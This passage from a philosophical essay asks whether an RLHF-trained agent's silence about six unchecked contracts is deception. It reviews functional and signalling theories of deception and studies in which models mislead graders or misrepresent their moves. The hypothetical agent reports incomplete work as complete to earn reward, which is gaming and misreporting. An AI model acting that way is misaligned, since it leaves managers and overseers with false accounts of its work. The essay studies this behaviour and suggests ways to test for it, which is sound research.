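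*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* offers some evidence that models learn to mislead by exploiting graders' mistakes. The researchers trained a model on a perfect reward, based on the correct answers, instead of the usual fallible one, and had people judge its answers to 160 questions. People's approval and their rate of accepting wrong answers rose much less than under the usual reward. However, on the questions about stories, the perfect reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and people chose "unsure". The comparison also depends on the original training, in which Chandna and colleagues found serious flaws.

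The claim that training kept the silence because it misled is the most demanding of the empirical premises. It excludes silences that spread only as by-products of something else that was rewarded. It also requires silence to do well compared with everything else the model might write, not just honest disclosure. In an example from Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, a misleading signal earns its sender 4 points, and the sender would earn nothing if the receiver knew the truth. But the average payoff for the available signals is 4.5, because another signal earns 12 without misleading anyone. Selection would therefore make the misleading signal rarer, and when it did occur, it could be an accident.

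The same could happen to the contract agent. Silence scores 0.8 and disclosure 0.5, so silence becomes more common if these are the only options. If the agent can also check all 40 contracts and score 1.0, finished jobs will become more common, and silence will decline once the average score passes 0.8. The argument is therefore strongest for jobs that the model could not finish, or rarely finished, in training.

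The remaining premise is a claim about what functions are, which no experiment on language models can test. Someone could accept all the facts about training and still hold that artefacts have only the functions their makers give them. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the omission has a function, not that the model represents anyone's beliefs. Garson mentions a possible link between the two, the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that learning can recruit an inner state as a sign of something outside. Applying that idea here would require an argument about the model's inner states as well as its reports.

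*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) uses a functional definition of deception, but the function comes from the prompt rather than from selection in training. A misleading message counts as deceptive if it serves the prompt's instructions. The definition doesn't mention intentions because the field has not settled whether attributing them to language models is useful. In the paper's experiments, 18 models played simple games for points and could send the other player a message about their move. All of them misrepresented their moves in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when it could help them win.

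Under Taylor and Bergen's definition, the benefit depends on the present task and not on the training history, which leads to a different conclusion about the contract agent. The manager asked for a check of 40 contracts, and misleading her about six of them does not help carry out that instruction. The agent's silence would therefore probably not be deceptive, even if it had been reinforced over years of training because it misled graders.

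### Whether training is selection

The fourth premise applies only if RLHF is a process of selection. The mathematics is encouraging. Fallis and Lewis describe the replicator dynamics, a standard model of how signals evolve, in which a signal becomes more common when its payoff is above average and rarer when it is below. For an answer y with probability p(y) and reward r(y), this can be written as

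rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

If the rewards stay fixed and the process starts from the untrained model's probabilities π0, then after a time t

p(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y) · t)

This is the earlier formula for the best possible result of RLHF, with t equal to 1/β. In the worked example β was 0.1, so ideal RLHF changes the probabilities of the two reports exactly as much as ten units of this evolution would.

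Different processes can reach the same end point. A programmer could calculate the final probabilities and write them straight into a machine without any selection. A function depends on how the behaviour became common, so the details of training matter.

In the simplest method, the model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and developers train the model to imitate the best one. This is selection in a plain sense, since the answers differ, the grader compares them, and the winner shapes the model's later answers. Other methods work on the weights more directly. After the model writes several answers, the algorithm uses gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the probability of each answer, to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Only the model's disposition to write answers of that sort outlasts this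 step, and there is only ever one set of weights.

This would be a serious problem for a theory that required copying. Garson's version handles it well, because he suggests that trial-and-error learning in animals may also consist in keeping one disposition over another. In that kind of learning too, a single brain changes and no individual lever press survives.

Adjusting weights by gradient is not always selection, however. The training on sample answers that comes before RLHF also makes some answers more likely at the expense of others, but it does so because someone chose those answers as samples, not because of any effect they had when the model produced them. Garson notes that animals, too, can learn by imitation without anything like selection. If the agent learned to be silent about gaps from sample reports that never mentioned them, its silence did not gain a function at that stage,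 unless people had picked those samples because the samples were misleading.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of selection. It covers training in which a model learns from its own answers, with a score used to choose among several candidates. The researchers varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16 in a model that exploited flaws in its reward. Higher-scoring candidates were hardly more or less aligned than lower-scoring ones, so choosing among them should have had little effect. Yet the model's alignment changed a great deal, and using a single candidate, which involves no selection, suppressed the bad behaviour about as well as using more. The researchers suggest that the choice of prompts and the style of the answers mattered more. A rise in omissions after training could likewise have little to do with which reports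 were selected.

Garson adds a requirement to keep his theory from assigning functions too widely. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson argues that selection needs a population, a group whose members affect one another's chances, and one beach rock's crumbling does not help another last longer. Rocks in a pile do grind each other down, so he also asks what fraction of the possible pairs interact. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4. Synapses competing for a single muscle fibre score close to 1.

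Possible answers to the same request do very well on this test. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so any gain for one must come from the others. Answers to different requests barely compete, but Garson addresses the same problem in the brain, where most nerve cells never interact. He argues that the relevant population is the small group competing for one target. On that view, silence would have a general function only if it had won many separate competitions, over contracts, programs and so on, for the same reason.

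The case is weaker for individual weights. Garson contrasts competing synapses with Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows stronger when one nerve cell often activates another. No other connection has to weaken, so he thinks the rule alone creates no new functions. A gradient step can likewise strengthen one weight without weakening another. So if RLHF creates a function, it belongs to the habit of writing silent reports, not to any particular weight.

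The population test may still assign functions to too many things. Garson discusses an imaginary machine that clones ball bearings according to how smooth they are. Smoothness does not become a function, he says, because the bearings do not affect each other's chances of being cloned. But if the machine had room for only a hundred bearings, they would compete for places, and by his test smoothness should then have a function, which is hard to believe. RLHF can also fairly be described as an engineer's machine that picks winners by a fixed score. Defenders of the argument can accept that smoothness would have a function in the crowded machine, or they can say that a function must belong to a living thing or a behaviour. Garson's paper does not settle which reply is right.

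### Objections from theories of signalling

The best-known rival to the functional account comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who models deception as a game between a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and the receiver acts on it. Skyrms measures the information that a signal m carries about a state q by how much it changes the probability of q:

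I(m, q) = log2( P(q given m) / P(q) )

A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if it systematically benefits senders and harms receivers. The benefit to senders explains why the misleading is not accidental, as function does in Artiga and Paternotte's account.

Fallis and Lewis accept the general approach but think Skyrms counts too many signals as misleading. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and someone turns over the third and finds it empty. The probabilities move from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One false possibility has become more likely, but nobody has been misled, because the person now knows more. Fallis and Lewis therefore call a signal misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. In their view, merely preventing someone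 from learning more keeps them in the dark but does not deceive them.

Once the mimicry is well established, a male firefly who sees the flash learns that some female is nearby, but the odds that she is a mate rather than a predator don't change. His probabilities have become more accurate, so Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash deceived males when the mimicry began but no longer does, though they admit that it still seems deceptive.

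A similar change could affect silent reports. Suppose the agent finishes half its jobs, never mentions a gap when there is none, and has a manager who knows its habits exactly. Before RLHF, when it hid 30% of its gaps, a report without a note would raise her confidence that the job was complete from 50% to 77%. After RLHF, when it hides about 90%, the same report would raise it only to 53%. Silence about an unfinished job would still mislead her, but only slightly, because she knows how often the agent hides gaps.

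Few managers know an agent's habits that well. The reward model in a typical training run stays fixed while the main model changes, so it does not learn to discount silence and can keep making the same mistake until developers retrain it. Male fireflies, by contrast, evolve along with their predators. This objection is therefore stronger against calling the agent's silence deceptive towards experienced users than against the claim that the silence acquired its function in training.

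Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, objects to judging signals one at a time. He treats the sender and receiver as jointly designing a code, and asks which codes would serve both when their interests differ. Skyrms's main example has three equally likely states, and a code that shares the losses fairly sometimes uses the same signal for two of them. When that signal is sent in the state where it is less common, the probability of the true state, given the signal, falls from 33% to 30%. The signal is misleading by Skyrms's measure and by the stricter ones that Fallis and Lewis discuss, and the sender benefits, but it is part of a code that a neutral designer might have chosen for both parties.

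Work reports are codes of this kind because they have to leave most things out. A manager who wants short reports might agree that "checked" can mean either a full reading or a search for key terms. The word would occasionally give her too much confidence in a contract, but the arrangement would still suit her. Martínez's point is therefore a good reason to assess an agent's whole way of reporting before calling any one omission deceptive. It does little to excuse leaving out the six contracts, since she would hardly agree to a code in which a clean list can mean that the agent checked either 40 contracts or 34.

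The functional account can also avoid the problem, because it does not define deception by who benefits. If people keep a code because it is informative enough, its occasional misleading uses are a drawback of the code, not its function. Martínez directs his argument mainly at Skyrms and does not deny that misleading others for one's own benefit is an important part of deception.

### When an omission copies a finished job

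Jonathan Birch, and later Fallis and Lewis, raised a different objection to the functional account, which had not defined "misinformative state". If it means a false belief, insects cannot be deceived, because they have no beliefs. If it means a shift in probability towards something false, as in Skyrms's theory, too many cases count as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies both taste bad and look alike. Seeing a monarch makes it more probable that the butterfly is a viceroy, but a bird that avoids both has not been deceived.

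Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply by redefining a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else, which they call the model. A stick insect partly copies a twig, and predators represent it as a twig. The model need not exist. A liar's sentence may be new, but it copies what an honest speaker would say if it were true. Artiga and Paternotte use "representation" broadly enough to include the states of simple animals, as long as those states can be true or false.

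This fits the contract agent well. Its list of 34 ticks can mislead because it is a partial copy of the list an honest agent would hand in after finishing the job. But the revised definition also narrows the case for calling omissions deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte now separate hiding the truth from deceiving, and no longer accept that keeping someone from learning a truth is enough for deception. They say they had included that condition only because some people might consider it sufficient.

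They illustrate the difference with camouflage. If a predator already represents the tree trunk as having no prey on it, a well-hidden moth keeps that false representation in place, which counts as deception. If the predator has no such representation, the moth only prevents it from forming a true one. A manager who reads the list and believes all 40 contracts were checked is like the first predator. A manager who skims it for risky clauses and never thinks about coverage is like the second, and on the revised definition the agent has not deceived her.

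The same distinction applies to the graders, whose reactions would have given the silence its function. A rater formed a false belief if they preferred the silent report because it seemed to cover everything, but not if they preferred it because it was shorter. For a reward model to be misled in this way, something inside it must represent how much of the job is done. The silence causes no false representation in a machine that only reacts to the wording of a note, although Fallis and Lewis allow in passing that one might speak of deceiving simple machines.

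## Whether the omission was selected because it misleads

Suppose a report with an omission scores 0.8. Training makes such omissions equally common whether the rater believed the report was complete or liked its brevity, and the resulting reports are identical. But on the selected-effect theory, the omission has the function of misleading only if the rater's false belief contributed to the score. The argument therefore requires evidence about why reports with omissions scored well.

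### Selection for size and selection of colour

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains the difference with a toy. A tube contains large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls, and the disks inside it have holes that get narrower towards the bottom. When someone shakes the tube, only the green balls reach the bottom. Size and colour go together perfectly, so selecting the small balls also selects the green ones. But the green balls fell because they were small. They would still have fallen if they had been blue, and a large green ball would have stayed at the top.

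In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* both smallness and greenness, but selection *for* smallness only. There is selection of a trait when the things that have it do better on average, whatever the reason, and selection for it only when having it causes them to do better. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals with thumping hearts outlived animals without them, but the noise was a by-product that did nothing to keep them alive.

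A sieve is an imperfect model of training, because changing a model's weights makes some answers more likely but removes none. In *From Toys to Games*, Luque (2016) makes a similar objection to the toy as a model of evolution, and replaces it with a computer game in which nothing dies. Each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one, and by the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red. All the balls are the same size, so there is selection for being blue but not for size. The distinction between causes and by-products does not depend on a sieve, so it can apply to RLHF.

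In the worked example, training selects silent reports, just as the toy selects green balls. Whether training selects *for* concealment depends on what other features of those reports helped earn them reward.

### What else could have earned the score

A report that leaves out the note about six unread contracts may score higher because it is shorter, not because it misleads. A rater with fifty reports to get through may prefer the shorter one. To test this, a researcher could add a harmless sentence as long as the note to the report that omits it. If brevity explains the higher score, the padded report should lose its advantage. The effect may differ between graders, since older reward models gave long answers higher scores and some newer ones give them lower scores.

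Not mentioning the unread contracts may also save work. To write an accurate note, the agent has to compare its log with the folder and list what is missing. If developers penalize each step, or cut off runs that go on too long, agents that skip this comparison will do better. The same pressure could explain why the contracts went unread, but an agent can leave six contracts unread to save time and still mention them. Removing the penalty for the final comparison would show whether the penalty caused the omission.

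A third possibility is that training selected for a uniform, confident style. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to hedged answers. A model trained against such a grader might learn to drop any sentence that sounds uncertain, including notes about gaps. If so, a confidently worded disclosure ("Six contracts remain unchecked; all findings below are final") should score about as well as no disclosure.

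The agent may also not know about the gap. We can test this by giving it a list of unopened files when it writes its report and seeing whether it mentions them. But an omission made in ignorance could still have been selected because it misleads. A report that leaves out the six contracts can fool a rater and earn 0.8 even if the agent has lost track of them. Training could then favour agents that keep poor track of what they skip, because those agents write the clean lists that raters reward. Under the selected-effect theory, even this forgetfulness could have the function of misleading, although the agent would be making an honest mistake each time.

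### Giving the rater the log

Sober describes how to separate the heart's two effects by experiment. The experimenter stops the heart from pumping but keeps the noise, then muffles the noise but keeps the pumping, and observes how the animals fare each time. The equivalent for the contract agent is to keep the silent report word for word but give the rater the folder and the log, so that the report can no longer mislead.

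In the worked example, the report that states the gap scores 0.5, the silent one scores 0.8, β is 0.1, and the agent is silent 30% of the time before training. The honest report already tells the rater about the gap, so suppose its score stays at 0.5. The result then depends on what the informed rater gives the silent report:

| Informed rater's score for the silent report | Rate of silence after training |
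|---|---|
| 0.8 | 89.6% |
| 0.6 | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% |

If a rater who knows about the gap still gives the report 0.8 because it is shorter, the omission rate reaches about 90%, as before. In that case, concealment made no difference, and the omission is a by-product of brevity. If the score drops to 0.3, the omission rate falls to about 5%, so the omission's earlier success depended on the rater not knowing about the gap.

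A score of 0.6 means that brevity and concealment both played a part. Silence had an advantage of 0.3 with the uninformed rater and keeps 0.1 of it with the informed one, so concealment accounted for the other 0.2. In the formula for ideal RLHF, brevity multiplies the odds of silence by e^1, or about 2.7, and concealment multiplies them by e^2, or about 7.4, which together give the original factor of 20. Silence can therefore be selected for both, in proportions that a developer could estimate, so asking which one it was selected for may be the wrong question.

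Results below 0.5 need more care, because an informed rater who gives 0.3 may be punishing the agent for trying to hide something as well as refusing to credit work it did not do. At 0.5, silence has no advantage left and stays at its starting rate of 30%. Any further drop measures how much raters dislike the omission once they notice it, rather than how much reward it gained by going unnoticed.

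Raters with logs may also become stricter in general. If they marked both reports down equally, the result would not change, because it depends only on the difference between the rewards. But it could change if they had so much to read that they stopped noticing tone and length.

A reward model complicates the test because it may never receive the logs and may respond only to the wording of a note. But if it learned to score notes lower from the choices of raters who had been fooled by reports without them, the raters' false beliefs are still part of the explanation. To find out, developers would have to collect new choices from raters who have the logs, train a second reward model on those choices, and rescore the same reports. Most biologists can experiment only on living descendants of the animals they want to explain, but developers who have kept the old reports and reward model can test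 the scores that shaped the agent.

### Scoring after the consequences

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the rater's knowledge to matter. It proves that when human evaluators see only part of what happened, RLHF can reward an agent for making its performance look better than it was. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest practical test in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, lets evaluators learn what came of the assistant's advice before they score it.

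The theory behind it separates two ways of valuing an answer. Write U(s) for how well things turn out for the customer if the world is in state s. An evaluator who scores on the spot has to guess at s, and the guess depends on what the assistant said:

score on the spot = Σ b(s | answer) × U(s)

Here b is the evaluator's belief after reading the answer. With hindsight, a simulated world supplies the state instead:

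score in hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s)

An answer can still affect the hindsight score by changing what the customer buys, but no longer by changing what the evaluator believes about the product. This works even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as its errors do not depend on what the assistant said.

The contract example fits the same pattern. Suppose a silent report is worth 1 if the job is complete and 0.3 if six contracts are missing. A rater who thinks there is a 71% chance that the job is complete will score it 0.8, since 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.3 is about 0.8. A rater who has the log and sees that six contracts are missing will score it 0.3. On these assumptions, the whole difference of 0.5 comes from a mistaken belief.

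Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b as shop assistants, using 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. A larger language model simulated both the evaluator and the world. In ordinary RLHF, the evaluator judged each conversation as soon as it ended, while in the hindsight version it waited until the simulated customer had decided what to buy and learned whether the purchase met the stated requirement. Satisfaction rose during training under both methods, but the real value of customers' decisions rose only with hindsight and fell below zero under ordinary RLHF.

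The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people, each of whom shopped with one of the assistants. A purchase that lacked the required feature counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on its price:

| | Ordinary RLHF | With hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
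| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

This comes close to giving the rater the log. Both assistants had the same shop, starting model and training method, and the main difference was what the evaluator knew when scoring. So at least part of what ordinary RLHF taught the assistant depended on evaluators not knowing how their purchases would turn out.

But evaluators saw the outcome rather than what the assistant had left out. A customer might buy a vacuum cleaner without learning that its filter type was unknown, and then find that it had the right filter. In hindsight she would have no reason to lower the score, although the assistant left out just as much as if the filter had been wrong. The experiment also combines omissions with false claims. In the example that Liang and colleagues print, the assistant trained with ordinary RLHF says that two televisions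 have 8K resolution when neither does. The comparison doesn't hold length and tone fixed either, so the hindsight assistant may have changed in those ways too.

The ratings in the top row raise a further doubt. Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally, with a difference of 0.05 against a typical spread of about one point. If these people had been the graders, misleading answers would have had almost no advantage over the more honest ones. But the training scores came from a simulated evaluator, and the human ratings compare finished assistants rather than rival answers to the same question, so misleading answers may have had a larger advantage in training. A closer test of omission would tell evaluators exactly which facts an answer left out, keep the outcome hidden, and match the answers for length.

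### A fixed closing list and a silence that depends on the gap

The calculations so far have treated silence as a choice the agent makes on unfinished jobs, but it could be part of a fixed habit. Suppose one agent ends every job with the same clean list, whether or not it has finished. Another writes "I opened all 40 files" when it has, and leaves the sentence out when its log shows a gap. Their reports on the 34-contract job are identical, but only the second agent's silence depends on the gap.

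It might seem that a fixed list cannot have the function of misleading, since it is usually true, like the capuchin's alarm call. Whether the comparison holds depends on which habits the list competed with in training. Suppose that the agent finishes 90% of its training jobs and the scores are as follows:

| Habit | Finished jobs | Unfinished jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a clean list | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
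| Clean list, with a note if there is a gap | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Rough notes and no list | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The fixed list beats rough notes by 0.30, and 0.27 of that comes from finished jobs, where the list is true. If rough notes were the only alternative, the list spread mainly because it accurately showed raters, in a form they liked, that the work was complete. Its misleading uses would be a by-product, as with the capuchin. But the fixed list beats the honest habit by just 0.03, all from unfinished jobs. If raters scored those jobs highly because they believed them complete, then the list's misleading effect explains why the agent settled on it instead of an honest list.

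On the theory Garson defends, a single closing list could have both functions, each acquired through selection over a different alternative. To acquire the function of misleading, the list would have to have been selected over an honest alternative. If the agent never wrote notes about gaps during training, the list could not have been selected over such notes because it concealed the gaps.

The agent that is silent only when its work has a gap could have learned this habit innocently, although it looks more suspicious because its silence can't have been rewarded on finished jobs. If raters sometimes checked claims about coverage and punished false ones, but never looked for missing notes, the agent would learn to write "I opened all 40 files" only when that was true. Its silence on other jobs would be a by-product of learning not to make false statements. Giving raters the log would help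 test for this too, since silence learned this way should not depend on raters overestimating the work.

An omission that depends on whether there is a gap is also less misleading to someone who knows the agent well. A manager who has often seen the usual sentence may notice when it is missing and ask why, but a list that never changes gives her no such clue.

In *Machine Bullshit*, RLHF made the shop assistant's claims depend less on the catalogue, which moved its behaviour towards a fixed habit. That result concerns assertions more than omissions, and it doesn't show which rival habits the assistant had tried. Even if an agent's silence depends on whether there is a gap, the agent only has to detect the gap and need not have any view of what the reader will believe.

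### Looking complete, misleading and pleasing the rater

Even if the test with the log supports concealment, the purpose of the omission could still be described as looking complete, misleading or pleasing the rater.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) argue that problems of this kind are fatal to Darwin's theory. When two traits always occur together, they say, the theory of natural selection cannot determine which was selected for, because both are equally correlated with success and selection responds only to correlations. Nature has no mind, so it cannot aim at one trait as a breeder could, and they doubt that there are laws of selection that could distinguish the two instead. Applied to the agent, the objection would be that a silent report on an unfinished job always looks complete and always gives a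 false impression, so training cannot select for one of these and not the other.

Sober replies that selection doesn't have to distinguish between the traits. In his view, selection for pumping blood means that pumping blood caused animals to survive and reproduce, and experiments can show whether it did. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that this makes the explanation empty, because if "selected for" just means "causes success", then the fact that a trait causes success cannot explain why it was selected for. Sober agrees that there is no further step between causing success and being selected for, but he doesn't consider this a defect.

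The objection does little to weaken the argument about AI, whoever is right about Darwin. In a reply to critics written for the paperback, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that there is a fact about which trait causes success and that scientists can discover it by experiment or by examining the mechanism, but they object that natural selection "can't look inside, and it can't run experiments". AI developers can do both. Sober (2008) also points out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that Fodor had already accepted that the structure of a sorting toy determines what it sorts for. RLHF is also a built mechanism, though a far more complicated one.

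Their other suggestion, to ask the breeder, works less well. A misled rater would say that she picked the more thorough report. No rater sets out to reward being misled, so by her own account she never selected for misleading reports. But her answer repeats the false belief she formed because of the omission. Checking the log can show that the report was not more thorough, and a second round of scoring can show whether she would still have picked it if she had known that.

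Experiments don't resolve a different difficulty, which Artiga (2011) raises in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their natural surroundings are usually flies, and therefore food. Philosophers have long argued over whether the frog's brain state represents a fly, food or a dark moving thing, and many have tried to settle it with Sober's distinction between selection for and selection of. Artiga objects that the distinction separates causes from non-causes, as with a polar bear's coat, which evolved because it was warm and not because it was heavy. It can't decide between the candidates in the frog's case, because all of them were causes. If flies had not been dark and moving, the frog would have missed them, and if they had not been food, it would have starved.

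The silence in the report likewise earns its reward through concealment only if the report looks complete, the rater forms a false belief, and the rater approves. Giving the rater the log can rule out the possibility that the rater simply likes reports that look complete. The informed rater sees the same tidy list, so if the score falls, tidiness alone was not enough to earn it. But even if the test shows that the false belief is necessary, it can't show whether the silence has the function of producing that belief, the complete look, or the rater's approval.

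Under both of Garson's rules, the omission's function is something other than misleading. If its function is to produce the reward, then the omission serves to please the rater, and if its function is its nearest effect, then it serves to make the output look complete.

It is true but uninformative to say that the omission was selected "to please the rater". Training keeps honest disclosures, correct sums and polite greetings for the same reason, so the description cannot distinguish the omission from anything else that scored well. The frog example has a similar problem. According to Artiga, the philosophers Goode and Griffiths argued that the reasoning meant to show that the frog represents food would, if taken further, show that it represents "a fitness-enhancing thing". Artiga adds that every other representation in nature would then have the same content.

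The nearest-effect rule has the opposite fault. It assigns the same function to an honest list and a misleading one, because the nearest effect of a clean list is to make the job look complete, whether or not it is. The rule works better for an agent that stays silent only when the work is unfinished. The nearest effect of that silence is always a false appearance of completeness, though creating that appearance is still a different step from misleading someone.

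Goode and Griffiths think that indeterminacy of this kind is harmless, because different sciences can use different descriptions. An engineer fixing the agent's reports might likewise say that silence makes the reports look complete, while someone studying the raters might say that it misleads the raters. Artiga objects that this makes what the frog represents depend on the observer's interests. Bergman argues that theories of mental content can accept indeterminacy as real. But the indeterminacy matters more than either response suggests for the functional account of deception, which requires a function of misleading. If it is indeterminate whether the silence has the function of misleading or merely of making reports look complete, it is also indeterminate whether the agent deceived the manager, even if we know every fact about the raters, the scores and the training.

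## Models that behave alike but were trained differently

On the functional account, an omission's purpose depends on how the model acquired the habit. Two models could therefore answer every question identically, yet only one of them would deceive its readers. Suppose the contract agent's history fits the account perfectly, so that raters without the log believed its clean lists and training made it silent for that reason. We can then test whether the account is reasonable by keeping the silence the same and changing either how it arose or who reads the lists.

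### A twin made by chance

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts or mean anything by its words. Millikan (1996) argues in *On Swampkinds* that because it has no ancestors, its organs can't work properly or improperly, and thinking is no more its brain's function than anything else the brain could be used for.

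The agent's counterpart would be a file of random numbers that happens to match its weights. For a small model with eight billion 16-bit weights, the chance of a match is one in 2^128,000,000,000. The counterpart would hand in the same 34 ticks, and the manager would draw the same false conclusion. On the functional account, both cause her error, but only the agent deceives her. Ordinary copies of the agent descend from the trained original, so if developers install it on a thousand servers, every copy's silence has the function of misleading.

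Theories of function that ignore history treat the agent the same as its twin made by chance. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini define a function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, such as survival or reproduction. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, they say the new trait has a function as soon as it helps, whereas a selected-effect theorist has to wait for later generations before assigning it one. The contribution must be regular, so a headache that happens to send someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office does not have the function of saving people from bombs.

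To apply this to an AI agent, which has no biological goals, we have to decide whose goals count. Silence about six contracts works against the manager's goals, so if hers count, misleading her is not its function. It might be if the vendor's goals count and clean-looking reports keep customers paying. Whichever goals count, the twin's silence would contribute to them in the same way. Dong and Piccinini also discuss the organisational account, on which a part has a function if it helps maintain the system that maintains it, as the heart does for the body. A list of ticks does not maintain the model that wrote it, except indirectly, because satisfied customers keep a product on sale.

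Artiga and Paternotte favour a compromise from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, on which a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it recently. The twin's silence has no such function on the twin's first day, but it could acquire one. If a company tried several models and kept the twin because managers believed its clean lists, the silence would then persist because it misleads.

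Whether the represented-aim account also ignores history depends on what representation is. The same weights and the same prompt produce the same internal activity, but Millikan thinks that thought requires the right history, so on her view the twin would represent neither contracts nor managers. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explores the alternative view that a model represents part of the world if relations among its inner states mirror relations in that part, and the model exploits the match to succeed at a task. The twin could meet that condition, provided that what counts as success does not depend on history.

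### A copy trained by imitation

Nobody will ever find the twin model made by chance, but developers routinely use distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *SWE-agent-LM-32B*, a coding agent, learned from records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 of the teacher's runs with 498 of the student's and finds that the student picked up every type of action the teacher used.

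A student can also pick up tendencies that its training text does not visibly express. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a model to accept a risk of human harm for the sake of a business objective and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary questions unrelated to safety, and Tang and Yen trained students on only the correct answers. One student avoided the harmful option in 31% of test scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. The effect was weaker with a second family of teachers and almost absent in one pairing. Tang and Yen did not test omissions, but a student might likewise learn not to mention gaps in its work without training on any work reports.

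Suppose a student model learns only by imitating the contract agent's lists, and no rater ever scores it. Imitation alone does not create a function of misleading, but the student's silence about its gaps might inherit one from the agent. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends Millikan's theory, in which a thing has a direct function if it descends by copying from ancestors that were selected for some effect. The student's silence seems to qualify, because the student would have learned to disclose its gaps if the agent had disclosed its own. But the student copies only the agent's behaviour. Its weights are different, and whatever makes it silent may have no counterpart in the agent.

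Millikan also recognises derived functions, which a product gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual leaf it may turn a green that no ancestor showed, and that green has the derived function of hiding the chameleon. A product can derive a function only if its producer has two functions and performs the second by performing the first, as the skin hides the animal by producing a matching colour. The producer must also have made the product in roughly its normal way.

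Distillation has the function of matching a teacher, whatever the teacher is like, and developers use it to supply customers with a cheaper model that is useful to them. The student's silence therefore derives the function of being useful, which it performs badly when it hides six contracts. The same silence can also have the function of misleading, which it gets by descent. The chance-made twin gets neither function, because it has no ancestors and its producer had no functions to pass on.

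Derived functions also complicate the verdict on the original agent. Roloff discusses an example from Garson and Papineau in which drugs release dopamine without any real reward, so the brain reinforces drug-taking. Garson and Papineau say this behaviour acquires the function of getting the drug. Roloff replies that it also derives functions from the normal learning system, because a product can have derived functions even when its production was somewhat abnormal. Misled raters affect RLHF similarly when they score unfinished work as if it were finished. If RLHF exists to produce useful reports, the agent's silence derives that function but fails to perform it. Roloff does not rule out that such behaviour also has the kind of function Garson and Papineau describe.

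Tang and Yen also tried a form of distillation in which the students wrote their own answers and the teacher scored them. The teacher's tendencies still passed to the students. If the contract agent scored a student's reports this way, training would select for resemblance to the agent's own reports, so omissions would score well because the agent would have made them too, not because they misled it.

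On a theory based on current contributions, the same verdict applies to the student and the agent if both do the same job. On a theory of recent selection, a long chain of students, each imitating the last, would eventually lose the function if misleading people did not help sustain the omission. Applying the represented-aim account requires evidence about the student's internal workings, because the student could learn to reproduce the teacher's lists without representing what readers will believe.

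### Silence learned from human texts

An agent could also have learned, before any rater saw its work, not to mention gaps in it. People omit such gaps from their reports, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those reports correctly, whether or not they misled anyone.

Philosophers disagree about how much purpose pretraining can give a model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that trained weights encode the functions a model was selected to perform. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more doubtful that pretraining involves the relevant kind of selection. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière are sympathetic to the view that pretraining alone does not give a model functions directed at the world, though fine-tuning or examples in a prompt might. Misleading a reader about unread contracts would be such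 a function.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points to a possible exception. It argues that fine-tuning can select a model's inner states for truthfulness, and that training on texts chosen for their truth might do the same. If so, training on texts chosen because they misled could give those states the function of misleading. For example, a model trained only on project reports whose gaps escaped the auditors would copy omissions that had survived because they fooled people. In ordinary text, though, most lists that look finished presumably describe finished work, so a model that copies their form and misleads someone resembles the capuchin that mistakes a shadow for a predator.

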